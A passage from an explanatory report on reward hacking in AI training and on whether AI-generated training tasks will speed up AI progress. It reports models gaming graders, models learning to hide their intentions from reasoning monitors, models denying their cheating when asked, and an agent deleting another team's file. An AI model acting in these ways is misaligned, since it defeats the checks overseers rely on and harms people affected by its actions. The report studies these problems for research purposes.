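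Rogero reports that using such a monitor in the reward, so that models are penalised for what they write in their reasoning, can teach them to hide their intentions while they keep cheating. The Qwen team's monitor for coding agents avoids part of this problem by checking commands, network requests and edits instead of reasoning. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of training altogether, but found in 2026 that a fraction of its runs had accidentally included it.

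A model's written reasoning can also become misleading without a monitor. In the British replication, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Golechha and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they compared only a few runs. If the result holds up, a developer who adds a KL penalty to limit reward hacking may make the remaining cases harder to find.

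### Inoculation prompting

Another approach, inoculation prompting, tries to limit what the model learns from cheating that gets past other safeguards. The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so successful cheating counts as doing what the user asked. If the instructions forbade it, training would reinforce disobedience along with the trick. The exception for the cybersecurity class in Evans's research is consistent with this explanation.

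MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this greatly limited the spread of misalignment, and Rogero describes it as more successful than training on human feedback. He adds that researchers have a poor understanding of why it works, and that its developers recommend it as one of several layers of protection.

The British replication didn't clearly confirm the benefit. Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, varying only what they added to its prompt. Two runs used inoculation prompts, which permitted or requested cheating, two discouraged it, one had a neutral addition, and one had none. The model learned to cheat in all six runs, and soonest when asked to. On the tests of disrupting a monitor and framing a colleague, the runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment, which the method is meant to reduce. However, each prompt was tested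 in only one run, and every run used a KL penalty that the team later linked to lower misalignment, so there may have been little for the prompts to prevent.

Even where inoculation works, the model still learns to cheat and gets less practice at the real task. The misalignment may also be hidden rather than absent. Rogero cites research by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which particular contexts could still trigger misaligned behaviour after common remedies had been applied. A developer who tested only in other contexts would think the remedy had worked.

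Telling a finished model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model reward-hacked in 80% of attempts at a task. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended gave 95%. A plea that the results would help Alzheimer's research gave 70%. The rates are all multiples of five, which suggests a small number of attempts, so the differences between prompts may be chance, but none of the prompts came close to stopping the behaviour.

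### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing rates of reward hacking by model. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
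| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences near the top mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using, which is harmful but isn't an attempt to deceive a grader.

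Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* mentions, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. This is a reason to want another group to repeat the tests, though it isn't evidence that the results are wrong.

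A model that rarely cheats on one set of tasks may still cheat often on another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks in July cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward-hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one coding benchmark.

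Studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero compares three. Two found that more capable models generally cheat more, although GPT models were an exception in one and Claude models in the other. The third found the opposite. Task difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, since some models that work honestly on standard tasks cheat on harder versions.

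## Whether AI-made training tasks will speed up AI progress

Cheaper training tasks can speed up AI progress only if a shortage of good tasks is holding developers back. The prices developers pay for tasks suggest that it is, at least partly.

### What a sound task costs

A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though Barber and Denain heard prices of up to $20,000 for a few complex software tasks. An environment that copies a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. That is still much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

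One founder called quality control the main bottleneck, because experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage and check. A researcher wondered how to make sure contractors weren't just using language models, so some of the tasks sold at these prices may already be AI-made.

Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

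500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

If a developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400 at the attempt length projected for 2026, or $480 at the 100,000 tokens per attempt observed in August 2025. The $15 is what customers paid for xAI's Grok 4, so it probably overstates a developer's own costs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025).

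Erdil and colleagues predicted that AI labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from cheap AI-generated ones, because poor tasks waste expensive compute. Their company, Mechanize, builds expensive tasks. They assume that cheap tasks must be poor.

Generated environments can be cheap. Hanchung Lee, in *The Training Grounds* (2026), cites an average cost of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, a system in which coding agents write the environments. An engineer paid $100 an hour would earn that in less than two and a half minutes.

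Suppose a generated task costs $4 and half of all generated tasks are faulty, roughly the share that Zhang and colleagues found impossible on their unrepaired websites. An engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each task and discards the faulty ones. Each sound task then costs ($4 + $50) / 0.5 = $108, nearly all of it for checking. The engineer could spend almost five hours checking each generated task before the sound ones cost as much as a $1,000 task made by people.

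Adding Mechanize's $2,400 of compute gives these totals:

| Source of the tasks | Cost per sound task, including training |
|---|---|
| Generated, unchecked | $4,808 |
| Generated, dropped if every attempt in the first run fails | $2,888 |
| Generated, checked by an engineer | $2,508 |
| Made by people for $1,000, all sound | $3,400 |
| Made by people for $2,000, all sound | $4,400 |

Unchecked tasks are the most expensive here because half of the compute goes to faulty ones, but the ranking depends on the price of compute. If training on a task costs only $480, each sound task in the unchecked set costs $968 in total, which is less than the price of a $1,000 task before any training. The second row also assumes that every faulty task is impossible, because one with a lenient verifier would not be removed after the first run.

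### The loop and Greenblatt's reply

Saving money on tasks doesn't by itself make progress accelerate. The argument for acceleration is that better models write better tasks, which train even better models, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek's experiment, in which a model learned from tasks written by another model with the same architecture, resembles one round of this cycle.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each round of AI improvement shortens the next. If building training environments takes a third of a laboratory's research effort and AI takes over all of that work, the laboratory can do the rest of its research 1.5 times as fast, but this is a one-time gain. If each doubling of ability instead takes 10% less time than the one before, progress is faster than exponential. Starting from a doubling time of four months, any number of doublings would fit into 40 months,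 unless something else slowed progress.

In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argued against expecting a jump in AI progress. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements were needed just to stay on trend. A steady trend is made up of many advances that each look exceptional to the people working on them. Any extra effort developers put into environments must come from other work that was probably almost as useful.

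He also expected AI systems to take on more of their own training gradually rather than suddenly, because they can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. He accepted that the loop could in principle make progress faster than exponential, but he didn't expect it to affect overall progress much. He didn't rule out a breakthrough, since he counted perhaps two in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend in AI.

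One reader objected that Greenblatt expected substantial gains from automating environment work but gave them little weight in his forecast. The two views are compatible if these gains replace others that are running out. That reasoning would apply to almost any advance, so it is a sensible default but doesn't show how large the gains from automating environment work will be.

Another reader had the opposite worry, that training agents to do work that takes people a month might require practice environments that also run for a month, at enormous cost. The attempts needn't take that long, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But long attempts are still expensive, and GRPO needs a group of them for each task.

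### Greenblatt's three years

Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to build a new class of environments. He estimated that to build good ones mostly by itself, an AI agent would need to be at least 80% reliable on tasks that take people 24 hours. He expected this in "maybe like 3 years", or around the late summer of 2028.

METR measures this kind of ability with time horizons. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's was 25 minutes when it came out in August 2025. Going from 25 minutes to 24 hours takes 5.8 doublings, so doing so in three years allows about 187 days for each. Greenblatt (2025) had estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. His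 guess therefore assumed that progress would slow somewhat.

It sped up instead. By early 2026, the 80% horizon on METR's chart had reached about 4 hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The remaining distance is a factor of six, or

log₂(24 / 4) = 2.6 doublings

Counting from March 2026, three doubling times give these dates:

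| Doubling time | Basis | 24-hour tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | December 2026 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | February 2027 |
| 210 days | Greenblatt's long-run estimate | September 2027 |

The first doubling time comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the second from METR (2026). All three dates are about a year or more ahead of Greenblatt's guess.

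Faisal also relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, Astra's 80% horizon would be about 7 hours, assuming the same ratio as GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. That again suggests the spring of 2027. If the work week is an 80% horizon, Astra has already met Greenblatt's condition.

These projections depend on uncertain measurements. Their target is 24 hours, but METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in the summer of 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that there were few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long they would take people instead of timing anyone. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon could be anywhere from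 5 to 66 hours. METR also changed its tasks between measuring GPT-5 and Mythos. That change alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are self-contained and come with automatic scoring, whereas building a good environment requires deciding how to score the task.

Naam uses company data to calculate an 80% horizon on real research work of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Going from 16 minutes to 24 hours takes 6.5 doublings. Even at 131 days per doubling, starting in October 2026, that would take until early 2029, so Greenblatt's guess looks slightly optimistic. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, while the companies' researchers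 know theirs well and would need less time for the same job.

### How much laboratories have automated

The most direct figure comes from OpenAI's account of its own work, as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 29% of tasks that involved creating training or evaluation environments, 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

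OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives success rates by the time a person would need:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are the company's own estimates, and its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also notes that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

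In tests for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. This is close to building training environments, because an evaluation, like a training task, needs a problem and a way to score it. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But designing a useful evaluation is harder than writing another booking task, because it has to measure something that existing evaluations don't.

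The evidence that AI progress as a whole is accelerating is stronger. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data by METR. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.) METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. This was an outside assessment, but Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

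Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate is well above that, though the low end of its range just reaches his. The result counts against Greenblatt's general expectation of slow, gradual help from AI. It is weaker evidence about training tasks, because the published findings don't separate environment building from coding, running experiments and agents' other work at Anthropic.

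### From writing tasks to grading them

Hanchung Lee argues that at $4 per environment, the bottleneck is now the quality of verifiers rather than cost. The earlier arithmetic also suggests that generating tasks faster would only leave more of them waiting to be checked. A developer could generate a million tasks for $4 million, but checking each one for half an hour would take 500,000 hours, a year's work for about 250 people.

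If writing a task takes 60% of the labour and checking it takes 40%, fully automating the writing lets the same workforce produce at most 2.5 times as many tasks. Any further gain has to come from faster checking.

Models can do some of the checking, but even the best ones in *VerifierBench* wrote verifiers that rejected about a third of valid attempts. At OpenAI's 29% success rate, an agent would need between three and four attempts on average to produce one acceptable environment, assuming attempts are independent, and a person or model would still have to identify it. In METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

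The bottleneck is tightest where no program can check whether the work is good. For a coding task, the system can run a reference solution and reject the task if the solution fails. Nobody can do the same for a choice of research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. AI-made tasks should therefore multiply fastest in work that is easy to check, and AI abilities are likely to improve most there too. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability, which relied heavily on coding and maths, had risen faster than before, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

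Business software may widen the range of work that is easy to check. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs focus on work that is valuable and quantifiable. The founder expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports, which a program can check.

But ease of checking doesn't explain the whole pattern. Software is usually easier to test than a written explanation, yet TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, compared with 58% of analytical tasks and 69% of communication tasks. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or they may have been graded less strictly because a plausible summary is easier to accept than a program that crashes.
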